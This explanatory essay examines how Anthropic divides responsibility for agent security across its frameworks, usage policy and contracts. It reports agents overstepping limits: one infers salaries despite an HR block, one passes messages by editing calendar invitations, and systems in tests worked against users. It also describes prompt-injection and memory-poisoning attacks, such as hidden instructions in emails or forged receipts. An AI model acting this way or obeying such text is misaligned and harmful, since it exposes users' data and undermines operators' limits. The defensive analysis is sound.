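# Anthropic's position on who should secure AI agents

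## The August 2025 framework for trustworthy agents

Anthropic is an American company that trains the Claude AI models. It sells its own agents built on those models, such as the programming tool Claude Code, and lets other companies build agents on Claude. When one of these agents deletes the wrong files or leaks a customer list, more than one party could have prevented it. Anthropic first set out general principles for securing agents in August 2025 and has returned to the subject several times since.

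### Agents and the parties around them

An agent is an AI model that decides its own steps and uses tools to complete a task, with limited human input. The definition goes back to Anthropic's *Building effective agents*, a December 2024 guide for programmers, which distinguishes agents from "workflows". In a workflow, programmers fix the sequence of steps in code and the model carries them out.

An agent runs in a loop, planning, acting, observing the result and adjusting until it finishes the task or needs a person, whereas a chatbot answers a question and waits for the next one. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) gives the example of claiming expenses from a business trip. Claude transcribes each receipt photo, picks out the amount and the vendor, and submits the claim. If the expense system flags a hotel bill for exceeding the nightly cap, Claude may ask whether it should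 fetch the company's expense policy from a shared drive, and then continue with what it finds. Besides the model, an agent needs a harness (the software and instructions that run the model in its loop), tools such as email or the expense system, and an environment to run in.

Several parties supply these parts. Anthropic, the model developer, trains the model. The deployer is the business or person that builds or runs an agent on Claude; Anthropic's documents variously call it a customer, an operator or a user. The end user gives the finished agent its tasks. Other companies make many of the tools, which often connect through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic released in November 2024. Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* (2024) explains that a company makes its data available through an MCP server, and an AI application connects to that server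 as a client.

Each connection is also a way in for attackers. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material the agent will read, to try to make it act against its user's wishes. An agent searching an inbox might open an email containing an instruction to forward the last ten messages to a stranger, and a vulnerable model might comply. In a submission to the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that an agent has no reliable way to tell genuine tool output from instructions planted inside it. Anthropic also warned that the operator of a remotely hosted tool can change its behaviour after a user has come to trust it.

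### Why the division is disputed

The model developer controls training, while the deployer controls what the agent can access and the setting it works in. A failure usually involves factors from both sides. The legal scholars Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) describe a similar division of knowledge in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*. Developers know their models' limitations and typical failures but not how anyone will use them. Deployers adapt the model to the setting where harm occurs, but they are often smaller and less technically capable than the developer. Users understand their own purposes best but may not know about flaws that others have already found.

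Sharing the information would only partly help, because companies keep some of it confidential and some risks appear only when different companies' components interact. Reed and colleagues conclude that giving one party every duty would make it answer for things outside its knowledge and control. They would keep the regulated business that uses the AI primarily responsible, but have regulators consider what each supplier contributed, knew and could have prevented. Their work is an argument about British and European regulation rather than a study of incidents, and it was funded by Microsoft, which sells agents.

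Vague duties can end up with whoever is least able to refuse them. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), an article on the EU's AI Act, cites evidence that software providers have in some settings pushed risk management onto end users, which works badly when those users lack practical control. The article also finds, as Reed and colleagues describe, that model providers have more expertise and resources, while deployers understand the context better.

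The question matters beyond Anthropic's own customers. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 widely used agents and found that nearly all of them rely on GPT, Claude or Gemini models. Most of the market therefore depends on the safeguards of a few developers. Outsiders can see little of what deployers add. Of the index's 240 safety-related entries, 135 have no public information, and the researchers found agent-specific safety evaluations for only four agents. They read public documents and did not test the products, so a safeguard may exist even where the entry is empty.

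### The five principles

On 4 August 2025 Anthropic published *Our framework for developing safe and trustworthy agents* (2025), a short policy post built around five principles.

The framework puts human control first. Agents are useful because they work independently, but people should keep control over how an agent pursues their goals, especially before high-stakes decisions. In Anthropic's example, an agent managing a company's expenses notices that the company is overspending on software. The company "would likely want a human to give approval" before the agent cancels subscriptions or switches to cheaper tiers.

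Claude Code is the model for this. As Anthropic described it in 2025, the tool started with read-only permissions. It could read files in the folder where the user launched it, but it had to ask before modifying code or systems. Users could stop it at any time and grant lasting permission for routine tasks.

That default changed on 14 August 2026, when Anthropic began starting new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans in "auto mode", in which a second model, called a classifier, screens each action instead of the user. According to Anthropic's current documentation, auto mode is now the default for interactive sessions in a terminal or the VS Code editor on every plan, except for organisations that use its configuration for US health-privacy law. The older arrangement is still available as "Manual mode". Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) attributes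 the change to users approving 97% of the prompts they saw. In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, a research vendor replaced one routine prompt with a plainly dangerous command. The testers caught it 13.6% of the time, while the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers may have been careless because they were not working on their own projects, but the 97% approval rate comes from real use and also suggests that human review is weak.

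Auto mode moves the job of checking each action from the end user, who had it under the 2025 default, to Anthropic's classifier. Users and administrators can switch auto mode off, and Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. Agents that deployers build with the Agent SDK, Anthropic's toolkit for custom agents, start in Manual mode unless the deployer chooses another mode. In Manual mode, the software refuses any action that needs approval until the deployer supplies a rule or a piece of code to approve it.

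The second principle is transparency. A manager who asks an agent to "reduce customer churn" might be confused when it contacts the facilities team about office layouts. A well-designed agent would explain that customers whose sales reps sit in the noisy open-plan area leave at a 40% higher rate. Claude Code shows its planned steps as a running to-do list that the user can question or change, though this protects only users who read it. Anthropic admits that it has not settled how much detail to show, since too little leaves people unable to judge the work and too much overwhelms them.

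The third principle is alignment with human values and expectations. An agent told to "organize my files" might delete apparent duplicates and rebuild the whole folder structure when the user wanted only light tidying. More worryingly, Anthropic reports that in tests of extreme scenarios, systems pursued their goals in ways that worked against users' interests. This is the least developed part of the framework. Anthropic writes that reliable measures of an agent's alignment are hard to build, and that until it has them, the control and transparency principles "will be particularly important."

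Training is the one safeguard that only the model developer can provide, but on this point Anthropic relied on people watching the agent. In April 2026, it described placing Claude in ambiguous situations during training and rewarding it for pausing instead of assuming. Claude checks in about twice as often on complex tasks as on simple ones, while users interrupt it only slightly more. Those figures don't show whether Claude pauses at the right moments.

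The fourth principle is privacy. An agent may learn of a confidential decision while helping one department with its planning, then mention it while helping another. The fifth principle, security, covers prompt injection and attacks that exploit weaknesses in the tools or subordinate agents an agent relies on. Anthropic lists more safeguards for these two principles than for the other three, and divides them among more parties.

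### Who is to act

Anthropic assigns the largest share of responsibility for securing agents to itself. It runs classifiers that detect misuse, including prompt injection, and its Threat Intelligence team watches for new kinds of malicious behaviour. It also keeps a directory of reviewed tools, which "must adhere" to its standards for security, safety and compatibility. This is the firmest wording in the framework for any outside party.

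The protection the directory gives depends on how Anthropic reviews tools. In July 2025 Anthropic told tool makers that meeting its standards did not guarantee a listing, and that it was still developing the submission process. It now scans each submitted connector (a link to an outside service) automatically and by default lists it under a "Community" label. Only some connectors go on to the slower "Verified" review, in which reviewers check that each tool functions. Anthropic forbids tool makers to hide instructions in a tool's description or collect data the tool does not need, and a maker who does not fix a violation can lose the listing. But Anthropic states in its security guidance for Claude Code that it "does not security-audit or manage any MCP server," so "Anthropic-reviewed" does not mean that someone has tested a tool's defences. It encourages people to write their own servers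 or use providers they trust.

Administrators at companies that use Claude choose which connectors their staff may use. Within those limits, the end user can allow or block a connector for a given task, and can grant access to information once or permanently. Anthropic built these controls, but their protection depends on administrators and users setting them sensibly.

Anthropic gives customers one direct instruction, in a single sentence that refers them to separate guidance on steps they "should take" to safeguard their data. These steps involve access permissions, authentication (confirming who is asking) and data segregation (keeping sets of records apart). All of them concern what an agent can reach inside the customer's own systems, which Anthropic can't configure from outside. This is the clearest division in the document between Anthropic's work and the deployer's.

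### Limits of the text

Anthropic calls the document an "early framework" and expects to revise it. It says it "aim[s] to adhere to" the principles when it develops agents. The framework includes no test of whether an agent meets them and no penalty for an agent that doesn't, so an outsider could not use it to show that Anthropic, or anyone else, had failed to meet them.

Some of this looseness is reasonable. Anthropic wanted guidance that people could adapt, and it notes that the right balance between autonomy and oversight "varies dramatically across scenarios." An agent that reads a calendar needs fewer checks than one that cancels contracts, so a fixed threshold would suit one of them badly, but that difference doesn't justify leaving the roles vague.

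The framework is also vague about who is responsible for what. It addresses "developers like Anthropic" who build agents, but Anthropic develops both models and agents, and the framework never separates the duties of training a model from those of building an agent on top of one. Suppose a retailer builds the expense agent from Anthropic's example, using Claude and its own harness. The agent wouldn't have Claude Code's approval prompts, so it would ask before cancelling a subscription only if the retailer built in that step or the model happened to pause. Anthropic doesn't say whether the first principle obliges the retailer to build that step, only that the company in its example would probably want it.

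The security section has the same gap. Anthropic writes that "Claude already uses a system of classifiers" but doesn't specify whether they cover agents that other companies run. It also doesn't say who should carry out some of its recommendations, such as that agent systems "should be designed to safeguard sensitive data." The post opens by praising two companies that built their own agents on Claude, the cybersecurity firm Trellix and the financial services firm Block, then takes its product examples from Claude Code and MCP. A company in their position could read all five principles and still not know which ones Anthropic had already taken care of. It would have to look for binding rules in its contracts and in Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026), which counts developers and businesses as "users" along with the people who use their products.

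## The 2026 account of four layers and the advice to the US government

On 8 January 2026 NIST, the US government's standards body, issued a public call for evidence, *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026). Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) wanted to know how companies measure and improve the security of agents. Anthropic (2026) replied on 9 March with a long technical submission, and on 9 April it published a shorter account for general readers, *Trustworthy agents in practice*. The April post restates the five principles of Anthropic's 2025 framework, but both documents are based on an idea that the framework lacked. They divide an agent into four layers (model, harness, tools and environment) and treat its security as a property of all four together.

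### The four layers

The travel-receipts agent depends on all four layers. Without tools, Claude could read a receipt but not file it. The environment matters too because the same agent has access to different data on a company laptop than on a personal phone, and the stakes differ.

Training is the main safeguard in the model. Anthropic trains Claude to recognise injected instructions and to pause when it is unsure, as with the flagged hotel bill. Only the model developer can control this training, though a deployer can choose a different model. Training cannot supply facts about the company that the model never sees. Anthropic accepts that training has a "ceiling", because whether an action is consequential often depends on the setting.

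A harness can hold firmer rules. Anthropic suggests two for the receipts agent: flag anything over a hundred dollars, and never submit a claim without the user's confirmation. Anthropic sets these rules for Claude Cowork, its agent for office work, because it writes the harness. A deployer that builds its own agent sets them itself. The confirmation step fails if the user approves claims without reading them. Input checks can also miss what Anthropic calls memory poisoning. If the agent saved a false expense rule from a doctored document that passed the checks, it may act on that rule weeks later.

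The safeguard for tools is narrow permission. The receipts agent may need to read some email but not the whole mailbox, and an agent that makes payments rarely needs to pay just anyone. Administrators and users choose the permissions, but only as finely as the tool's maker allows, and Anthropic describes support for fine-grained limits as uneven. Even with narrow permissions, the receipts agent can still file an incorrect claim using a tool it is allowed to use.

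The environment imposes hard limits through sandboxes and controls on outgoing network traffic. A company's IT department would normally set these limits when an agent runs on the company's systems, a private user when it runs on a home computer, and Anthropic when Anthropic hosts it. The limits hold whatever the model attempts, but they don't prevent mistakes within them. For example, a sandbox that lets the agent reach the expense system won't stop it from filing the same expense twice.

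### Why access decides the damage

Anthropic argues that security testing is more useful when it focuses on what happens after an attacker fools the model, because the harness and the environment determine the outcome. Most testing focuses on whether an attacker can fool the model.

Suppose a forged hotel receipt contains hidden instructions to send the user's files to an outside address, and the model follows them. If the agent runs in a sandbox that holds only the receipts and can contact only the expense system, the attacker gets almost nothing. If the agent can read the shared drive, use stored passwords and reach the open internet, the company may lose its data. The model makes the same mistake in both cases. Anthropic therefore wants deployers to ask how much damage a compromised agent could do, since no model will ever resist every attack. ACT, an association of app developers, made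 much the same argument in its own reply to CAISI.

This is sound, ordinary security reasoning, but Anthropic supports it with argument, not measurements comparing the layers. It also says the threats it lists come from its own research and simulated attacks, not observed incidents. The advice suits some agents better than others. Anthropic acknowledges that an agent meant to handle whatever its user asks needs broad access, so its security depends more on the other layers. The receipts agent can work in a small sandbox, but an assistant that runs someone's entire inbox can't, so the model's own resistance to attack matters a great deal there.

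### What Anthropic asks of each party

Anthropic points deployers to a set of "established practices":

- run agents in a sandbox;
- apply least privilege, so that a compromised agent does not open up the rest of the organisation;
- monitor for unusual behaviour;
- check what goes into the agent and what comes out;
- keep audit logs that investigators can use after an incident;
- isolate sessions, so that one session's memory cannot leak into another or corrupt it.

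It also advises testing any connector from outside its reviewed directory in a sandbox before giving it access to real data. The precautions a deployer needs depend on what the agent can access and change. A coding assistant confined to a scratch folder needs fewer than an agent that can change live systems.

Anthropic says less about its own part. It writes that model developers "have work to do on robustness to these attacks." It says it already counters prompt injection with training, classifiers that examine Claude's inputs, outputs and internal activity, and permission prompts in its products. In April it added that even together these measures are no guarantee, and encouraged customers to think carefully about the tools, data and permissions they give an agent. Anthropic does not specify in either document how robust a model should be before a company sells it for use in agents. Its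 list for deployers is more specific, though it is also non-binding advice.

Anthropic does not assign owners to the four layers in either document. It writes that the safeguards "we and others build" must account for all four, and much of the work it describes as its own lies outside the model. For example, Plan Mode, a Claude Code feature, shows the user a full plan to edit or approve before Claude acts. Pik (2026), in *Anthropic's Shared Responsibility Security Model for AI Agents, Explained*, draws a sharper division than Anthropic does, assigning the model to the model provider and the harness, tools and environment to the deploying organisation. Pik calls this division the framework's core message.

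Pik's table fits a company that builds its own agent, because that company controls most of the three outer layers, but it doesn't fit a customer of Claude Code or Cowork, because Anthropic writes the harness for those products. Pik is a co-founder of Backslash Security, which sells protection for the three layers he assigns to customers.

### A framework that does name owners

The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry project, has tried to settle who is accountable for each activity, which Anthropic did not do. *Who's Responsible When AI Goes Wrong?* (2026), CoSAI's announcement of its framework, describes a familiar pattern in which the model provider blames the configuration, the cloud provider blames its tenant, and the application team blames the model. CoSAI's *AI Shared Responsibility Framework* (2026), approved on 26 May, aims to end this with a rule that there should be "exactly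 one accountable party per activity."

The 2026 account illustrates the four layers with a prompt injection that makes a customer-service chatbot reveal personal data. The model provider is accountable for the model's susceptibility and for documenting known weaknesses. The platform provider is accountable for isolating its customers from one another. The application developer is accountable for input checks and for the access controls that should have kept the chatbot away from the data. The deploying organisation is accountable for classifying the data, deciding what the chatbot may access and having an incident plan.

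CoSAI also shifts accountability as agents become more independent. When a person starts every action, the user or their organisation keeps most of the accountability. Once the agent carries out approved plans or works under supervision, the application developer becomes accountable for its behaviour. At the two highest levels of autonomy, where people are least likely to catch a mistake, the application developer shares accountability with the provider of the agent platform, which is hard to reconcile with the rule of one accountable party.

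CoSAI leaves it to law and contracts to set the consequences for a party that fails. An Anthropic employee reviewed the framework and co-chairs the coalition's technical steering committee. But according to a disclaimer, the framework does not necessarily represent the views of members or reviewers, so it is not evidence that Anthropic accepts its division of responsibility.

### Harm without an attacker

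Responsibility is harder to assign when no control has visibly failed. Anthropic describes harms that occur when nobody attacks or misuses the agent and it stays within its permissions. In one example, a user tells an agent to delete emails from the past month and from one sender. The user means only emails that meet both conditions, but the agent deletes all that meet either. In another, a company bars an agent from its HR system, but the agent works out employees' salaries from budget documents, public information and offer letters in shared storage. In a third, an agent without email access passes on a message by editing a calendar invitation.

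NIST's standard definition of a cybersecurity incident fits these cases badly because it covers acts "without lawful authority" that endanger the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information. The agent that inferred the salaries had permission to open every document it read. Anthropic found the same gap across several NIST publications, each of which is written for cases involving an outside attacker or a person misusing the system. It asked NIST to develop shared terms for what went wrong. Anthropic calls this kind of harm the "central case" for agents that take consequential actions.

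Anthropic does not say who should be responsible for these failures. It classes them as neither conventional bugs nor user errors, which leaves no obvious party at fault. In the email case, the user could have prevented the loss by writing a clearer request, the model by checking what the user meant, or the harness developer by requiring confirmation before a bulk deletion. Confirmation is probably the most dependable safeguard, because it works however the user phrases the request. In the salary case, the company blocked access to one system but left the same information available in another, so least privilege would have helped. But an employee would be expected to know not to piece together colleagues' pay, and teaching an agent that kind of judgement is the model developer's job.

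CoSAI's rule gives a plainer answer for supervised agents, namely the application developer. For Claude Cowork that would be Anthropic itself.

The argument about access is also weaker in these cases. A sandbox contains a compromised agent, but here the agent does its damage with access that someone meant it to have. The more relevant safeguards are those Anthropic places in the model and harness: asking when unsure, showing a plan before acting, and flagging actions that are hard to undo.

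US agencies have since supplied some of the missing vocabulary. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), a set of voluntary practices from October, defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise its operator's explicit or implicit limits. Actions that result from prompt injection don't count. The salary and calendar cases would probably qualify, since both agents got around a restriction. The email case is less clear, because the user did tell the agent to delete emails. The definition identifies the AI system as the source of the incident but does not specify which company is responsible. In November, NIST (2026) released a separate draft that extends its vocabulary to agents but covers only attacks.

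### What the usage data can support

Anthropic's advice on oversight draws on its study *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which examined how people used Claude between late 2025 and early 2026. The researchers combined a random sample of 998,481 tool calls (single uses of a tool) from the public API, through which other companies build on Claude, with data from Claude Code, where they could follow whole sessions. For privacy reasons, Claude did the classifying, including judging how complex each task was.

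Anthropic told CAISI that Claude asked for clarification on 16.4% of turns in the most complex tasks. A turn is the work Claude does between a user's message and its next stop. Pik cites this rate as a sign that human oversight has failed, while Anthropic reads it as a sign that Claude has some sense of its own uncertainty. The rate alone isn't enough to determine which reading is right.

People with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share exceeded 40%. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people who had used it around ten times. Anthropic concludes that, with experience, users moved from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in.

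That is plausible, but the researchers note other explanations. Experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more input. Manual approval was also the default at the time, so some users may have just turned off a setting they disliked. Users also interrupted for various reasons, most often (32%) to supply missing technical context or corrections. Another 17% of interruptions came when Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. The study doesn't measure how many harmful actions the interruptions prevented. Nearly half of the API tool calls were for software engineering, where people can test the result before releasing it, so the pattern may not carry over to an agent that files expenses or handles patient records.

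The limits on what Anthropic could see may be the most revealing part of the study for deciding how to divide responsibility. Anthropic cannot reliably link separate API requests into one agent session, and it cannot tell whether a customer's staff later review the agent's work. About 80% of the tool calls appeared to come from agents with at least one safeguard, but Claude had to infer this from the context of single calls. Anthropic can spot some suspicious requests to an agent that another company built, but only the deployer can follow everything that agent does.

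### The requests to government, and a tension

Anthropic first asks for shared benchmarks. Companies test their own agents against prompt injection using their own methods, with no independent verification, so a bank cannot compare two products. In its submission, Anthropic asked for tests that resemble real deployments rather than tests of a model in isolation. It accepted that regulators might, "where appropriate", write expectations about measurement into their rules.

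Anthropic also wants companies to publish more evidence about how people use agents and which controls work, with NIST as a clearinghouse. It has gone some way toward this with a pilot, described in *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude*, in which three outside institutions designed and ran their own studies on Claude usage data.

Third, Anthropic asks for open standards led by industry, with government as an observer or adviser. Its example is its own protocol, MCP, which it donated to the Linux Foundation in late 2025. Open protocols let engineers build a security feature once for everyone. They also benefit a company that would rather compete on models than pay for access to other companies' integrations.

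Finally, Anthropic asked the government to avoid prescriptive technical mandates. Many trade associations also urged voluntary guidance, according to *Securing AI Agent Systems*, the Technology Policy Institute's comparison of the replies.

This last request is in some tension with the argument about access, because if the harness and environment determine how much harm a failure does, standards would seem to belong there. Anthropic instead steers NIST towards the model, where it thinks tests carry over from one product to another. It warns that "product-layer" controls depend on each product's users and setting, and says NIST should take them on only if it can keep pace with change and explain what such standards would add.

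The reason is a good one for fixed designs. A rule in March 2026 requiring human approval of every action would have locked in the default that Anthropic has since dropped from Claude Code. The usage study also supports this caution, though it doesn't show that watching and interrupting is safer than approving each action.

The reason is a much weaker argument against basic requirements that leave the design open. Anthropic calls sandboxing, least privilege and audit logs established practices. A standard could require deployers to document what their agents can reach, keep usable logs and show that someone can stop the agents, without specifying the design of the approval screen. Anthropic comes close to proposing this for tools when it asks NIST to describe what "secure-by-default" means and how a marketplace should vet its listings. It doesn't say whether the sandbox around an agent is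 part of the product layer that it wants NIST to approach carefully.

Other respondents seem to have wanted more help at this level. *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations* (Riggs, Hamin et al., 2026), NIST's overview of the replies, lists implementation guidance among the roles that commenters saw for government. Such guidance would help a small firm deploying its first agent more than a better benchmark of the model would, because the sandbox and the permissions are the parts the firm has to set up itself.

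## What the usage policy and contracts require of deployers

Anthropic's Usage Policy binds deployers because it is part of their contracts with Anthropic. It mostly limits what people may use agents for. Nothing in it forbids a firm from running its agent without a sandbox and giving it every password, although doing so goes against what Anthropic recommended to CAISI. The contracts also set out who pays when an agent causes a loss.

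### The rule on agents

Anthropic's *Usage policy update* (2025) came out eleven days after its framework for trustworthy agents, and the new rules took effect on 15 September 2025. Anthropic was concerned that more capable agents would make malware and cyberattacks easier to scale, so it added a section on breaking into computers and networks. The policy contained little about agents specifically. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms, includes a March 2026 copy in its entry *Agentic AI Minimal Footprint and Human Oversight Requirements*. In that copy, the whole rule is that agentic uses "must still comply with the Usage Policy."

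That sentence linked to a help article, Anthropic's *Using Agents According to Our Usage Policy*, which lists prohibited uses of agents, including tracking someone's movements without notice or consent, copying legitimate websites, spamming crisis helplines and entering another person's account with their stored credentials. Nearly all of the examples describe deliberate misuse, so a deployer can learn from them which jobs to refuse, but not how to keep a legitimate agent from going wrong.

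The current policy, which took effect on 12 November 2026, makes users responsible for ensuring that agents they "build or deploy" comply, including when those agents act through tools, browsers or connected systems. The old sentence didn't mention the agent's own actions or specify who had to control them. Cornelißen (2026), in *Claudes neue Usage Policy*, a German guide for product teams, concludes that a company can't excuse itself by saying the agent acted on its own. That may already have been Anthropic's view, since its *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) describes most of the changes as clarifications of existing rules.

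The new sentence still doesn't divide responsibility between the company that builds an agent and the one that runs it. If a software firm builds a booking agent and a clinic deploys it, the sentence covers both. It also requires only that the agent comply with the Usage Policy, and an agent that deletes the wrong emails doesn't obviously break any of the policy's prohibitions.

The usage policy is harder to apply to prompt injection, as when an agent obeys instructions hidden in an email and sends a customer list to a stranger. The policy prohibits sharing personal information in breach of privacy law, and the deployer is responsible for its agent's compliance, but nobody at the company chose to share the list. Anthropic doesn't specify whether it would consider this a violation by the deployer.

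*Claude's Constitution* (January 2026), which sets out how Anthropic wants its models to behave, defines operators as the companies and individuals that build on Claude. It says that by accepting Anthropic's usage policies, operators take on responsibility for making sure that people use Claude appropriately on their platforms. A deployer's obligations come from those policies and the terms it agrees to, because the constitution is not a contract.

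### High-risk decisions

The policy is stricter when a decision could seriously affect someone's life. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers*, compared the old and new texts and found that Anthropic had replaced seven broad high-risk categories with 11 named areas. These are legal advice, medicine, finance, credit, insurance, housing, employment, education, access to healthcare, public benefits and legal status.

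In these areas, a qualified person must "meaningfully review" Claude's recommendation before anyone receives it as advice or acts on it. Anthropic requires the reviewer to have relevant training or experience, a licence if the law demands one, and the authority to change the result. The reviewer remains responsible for the result's accuracy. An agent therefore can't reject a job applicant or refuse a loan until a qualified person has reviewed its recommendation.

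Anthropic's usage policy requires an approval step only where a mistake could leave someone without a job, a home or medical treatment. This narrow requirement is compatible with Anthropic's call for the US government to avoid prescriptive technical mandates. It is less clear how anyone would establish that a review was meaningful. Claude Code users approved nearly every prompt they saw, which suggests that people facing a steady stream of requests soon stop looking closely. The policy does not limit how many cases one reviewer may handle or require a check on how often reviewers disagree with the model.

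Deployers must also clearly tell anyone who receives such advice, or is the subject of such a decision, that AI was involved, though they don't have to name Claude. The earlier wording, which appears in ConductAtlas' *High-Risk Use Case Operator Safeguard Requirements*, required disclosure when a company presented the model's outputs "directly to individuals or consumers." Under that wording, an employer that rejected an applicant based on Claude's ranking, but never showed the applicant the ranking, probably didn't have to disclose that AI was involved. Now it does.

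In August 2025, Anthropic said that the high-risk duties applied only to consumer-facing outputs and not to dealings between businesses. The new text also drops that limit. The duties now apply to anyone who uses Claude to make a high-risk recommendation, including a warehouse that uses an agent to set its workers' shifts and a bank that assesses borrowers with software it bought from another company. According to Cornelißen, Anthropic maintains that the duties haven't changed. That is hard to reconcile with the 2025 announcement, but the announcement may have described the rule too narrowly, because the policy in force at the time already required human review of decisions "directly affecting individuals or consumers".

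The requirements have become lighter in other respects. Rijo notes that automatically generated content for publication is no longer on the high-risk list. Anthropic also exempts general information, internal research, and cases where the model carries out a decision a person has already made. Where the law allows, an agent may pay an insurance claim in full without human review, because the outcome is wholly favourable to the claimant. A qualified person must review the decision before the agent pays only part of a claim.

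### Machines that can injure people

The 2026 policy adds rules for hardware that acts on Claude's outputs without human approval and could hurt someone, such as a delivery robot on a pavement, a factory press or a pump that gives a patient a drug. A qualified person must be able to watch the hardware and stop it at any time. The hardware must also stop or hold a safe state if that person intervenes or if it loses its connection to Anthropic's services.

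The most demanding requirement is that the equipment itself, or a controller that doesn't depend on the model's output, must enforce limits on things like speed, force, temperature and dose. If an attacker tricked the model into ordering ten times the right dose, a pump with such a limit wouldn't deliver it. For dangerous machines, Anthropic has turned its advice to CAISI about firm limits around the model into a binding rule. Anthropic also tells users to consider prompt injection when they connect Claude to hardware.

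The policy has no equivalent requirement for agents that handle money or data. A deployer must build a hard limit into a drug pump but not into an agent that pays invoices, though a payment limit is much easier to build. Household devices are exempt if they operate within the manufacturer's safety limits and could cause nothing worse than discomfort or inconvenience.

### What the contracts add

A business that builds on Claude through the API normally accepts Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, which incorporate the Usage Policy. Outside the high-risk areas, the business must judge whether Claude's outputs suit its purpose and whether a person should review them. It must also warn its users not to rely on factual claims without checking them.

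The customer is responsible for all activity under its account, and the clause makes no exception for actions an agent took unprompted. Anthropic takes no responsibility for features that other companies provide through its services. That wording seems broad enough to cover another company's connector, even one listed in Anthropic's directory.

Each side also gives the other an indemnity, a promise to defend it against certain lawsuits by outsiders and to pay any judgment. Anthropic's covers only claims that the customer's paid use of Claude, or the resulting output, infringed someone's intellectual property, so it wouldn't cover a suit over leaked medical records. It also excludes claims to the extent that they arise from combining Claude with technology Anthropic didn't supply. A deployer that adds its own harness and tools is therefore probably less protected by this indemnity than a company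 that only uses Claude to draft text.

The customer's indemnity is broader and covers third-party claims related to the data that the customer or its users submit, or to use that breaks the Usage Policy. A harness sends the model the emails and files that the agent reads, and these would probably count as the customer's inputs even if an attacker wrote them.

Anthropic provides Claude "as is", with no warranty that its outputs are accurate or free of errors. Neither side can claim indirect losses such as lost profits or lost data, and neither is liable to the other for more than the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months. These limits apply even to negligence, but not to the indemnities.

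### A worked example: $500,000 to the wrong account

Suppose a bookkeeping firm pays Anthropic $40,000 a year and runs a payment agent built on Claude. The agent misreads an invoice and sends $500,000 of the firm's own money to the wrong company, and the firm can't recover it. Paying invoices isn't a high-risk use under the policy, so the firm was free to let the agent pay without approval.

To recover anything from Anthropic, the firm would first need a legal basis for its claim. That would be difficult, because Anthropic gave no warranty of accuracy and left the decision about human review to the firm. The firm would also have to show that the $500,000 was a direct loss. Even if it won on every point, it could recover at most $40,000 and would bear the remaining $460,000. If the firm had signed up only three months earlier and paid $10,000, the cap would be $10,000.

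The cap is much lower if the mistake came from a beta, or trial, feature. Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* limit its liability for beta services to $1,000 or the past year's fees, whichever is less. The firm would recover at most $1,000 and lose the other $499,000. Anthropic also owes no indemnity for beta services, though the customer's indemnity to Anthropic still covers them.

If the money had belonged to a client, the client could sue the firm. Anthropic wouldn't have to defend the firm, because the claim has nothing to do with intellectual property. The firm could owe the client the full $500,000 plus legal costs, and still recover no more than $40,000 from Anthropic.

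If the client sued Anthropic instead, the cap wouldn't limit its claim, because the client has no contract with Anthropic. The firm would probably have to pay for Anthropic's defence and any judgment against Anthropic, also without a cap, because the claim would relate to an invoice the firm had submitted. The firm would be excused only to the extent that the claim arose from Anthropic's own fraud, wilful misconduct, violation of law or breach of contract, a list that doesn't include negligence.

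A breach of the Usage Policy would give Anthropic a second ground for the indemnity. The help article forbids using a stored password to log in to someone else's bank account without permission. If the agent had made the payment that way, the firm would have to cover outside claims related to the breach, whatever data it had submitted. Anthropic could also suspend the firm's account. If no outsider sued, the 12-month cap would still limit Anthropic's own claims for damages against the firm. It is unclear whether the original mistake would count as a breach, because the help article also forbids "unauthorized" financial transactions but seems to be aimed at deliberate misuse.

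All of this follows from the published terms, but a large customer may have negotiated better ones, and local law may override some of the limits. Anthropic also reserves the right to agree to different use restrictions with some government customers.

Caps like this are common in business software, and there is a practical case for this one because the firm, unlike Anthropic, could have set a payment limit or required a second signature. But the cap also applies when the fault lies in the model, which only Anthropic can fix. CoSAI would hold the model provider accountable for a model's susceptibility to prompt injection, but Anthropic's standard contract limits what a deployer harmed by that weakness can recover to a year's fees.

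### Individual users

People who use Claude privately accept different terms. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025), effective from 8 October 2025, make the user responsible for "all Actions", which are things Claude does on the user's behalf, such as operating software or processing data, although Anthropic warns in the same section that they may not "operate as you intended." Anthropic limits its liability to $100 or the user's payments over the previous six months, whichever is greater, so the limit is $120 for someone who pays $20 a month. The user also agrees to cover Anthropic's losses from claims related to their use of the service, even if they broke no rule.

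These terms fit awkwardly with auto mode in Claude Code. Anthropic's classifier now checks each action by default, but under the 2025 terms a Pro subscriber is still responsible for any action it allows.

### What Anthropic keeps

Anthropic keeps the power to monitor and stop agents. Its Safeguards Team looks for violations, and automatic safeguards block some outputs as the model produces them. A block doesn't in itself mean that a customer has broken the policy. Customers whose legitimate work is repeatedly blocked can apply for adjusted safeguards through the Cyber Verification Program or the Life Sciences Verification Program.

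Under the 2025 policy, Anthropic could restrict a customer's access if it learned of a violation. Rijo points out that it can now act on suspicion alone, though it has also added warnings as a milder response. The Commercial Terms set a somewhat higher bar, allowing Anthropic to suspend a customer only if it reasonably believes or determines that the customer or one of its users has broken the rules. Anthropic promises reasonable efforts to give notice but accepts no liability for the consequences. One end user's misconduct could therefore halt a deployer's agent halfway through a payroll run, and the deployer would bear any losses.

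Anthropic has these powers but no duty to use them well. It doesn't promise customers that its monitoring will catch a hijacked agent, and a deployer that relied on that monitoring would face the same "as is" clause and cap as the bookkeeping firm.

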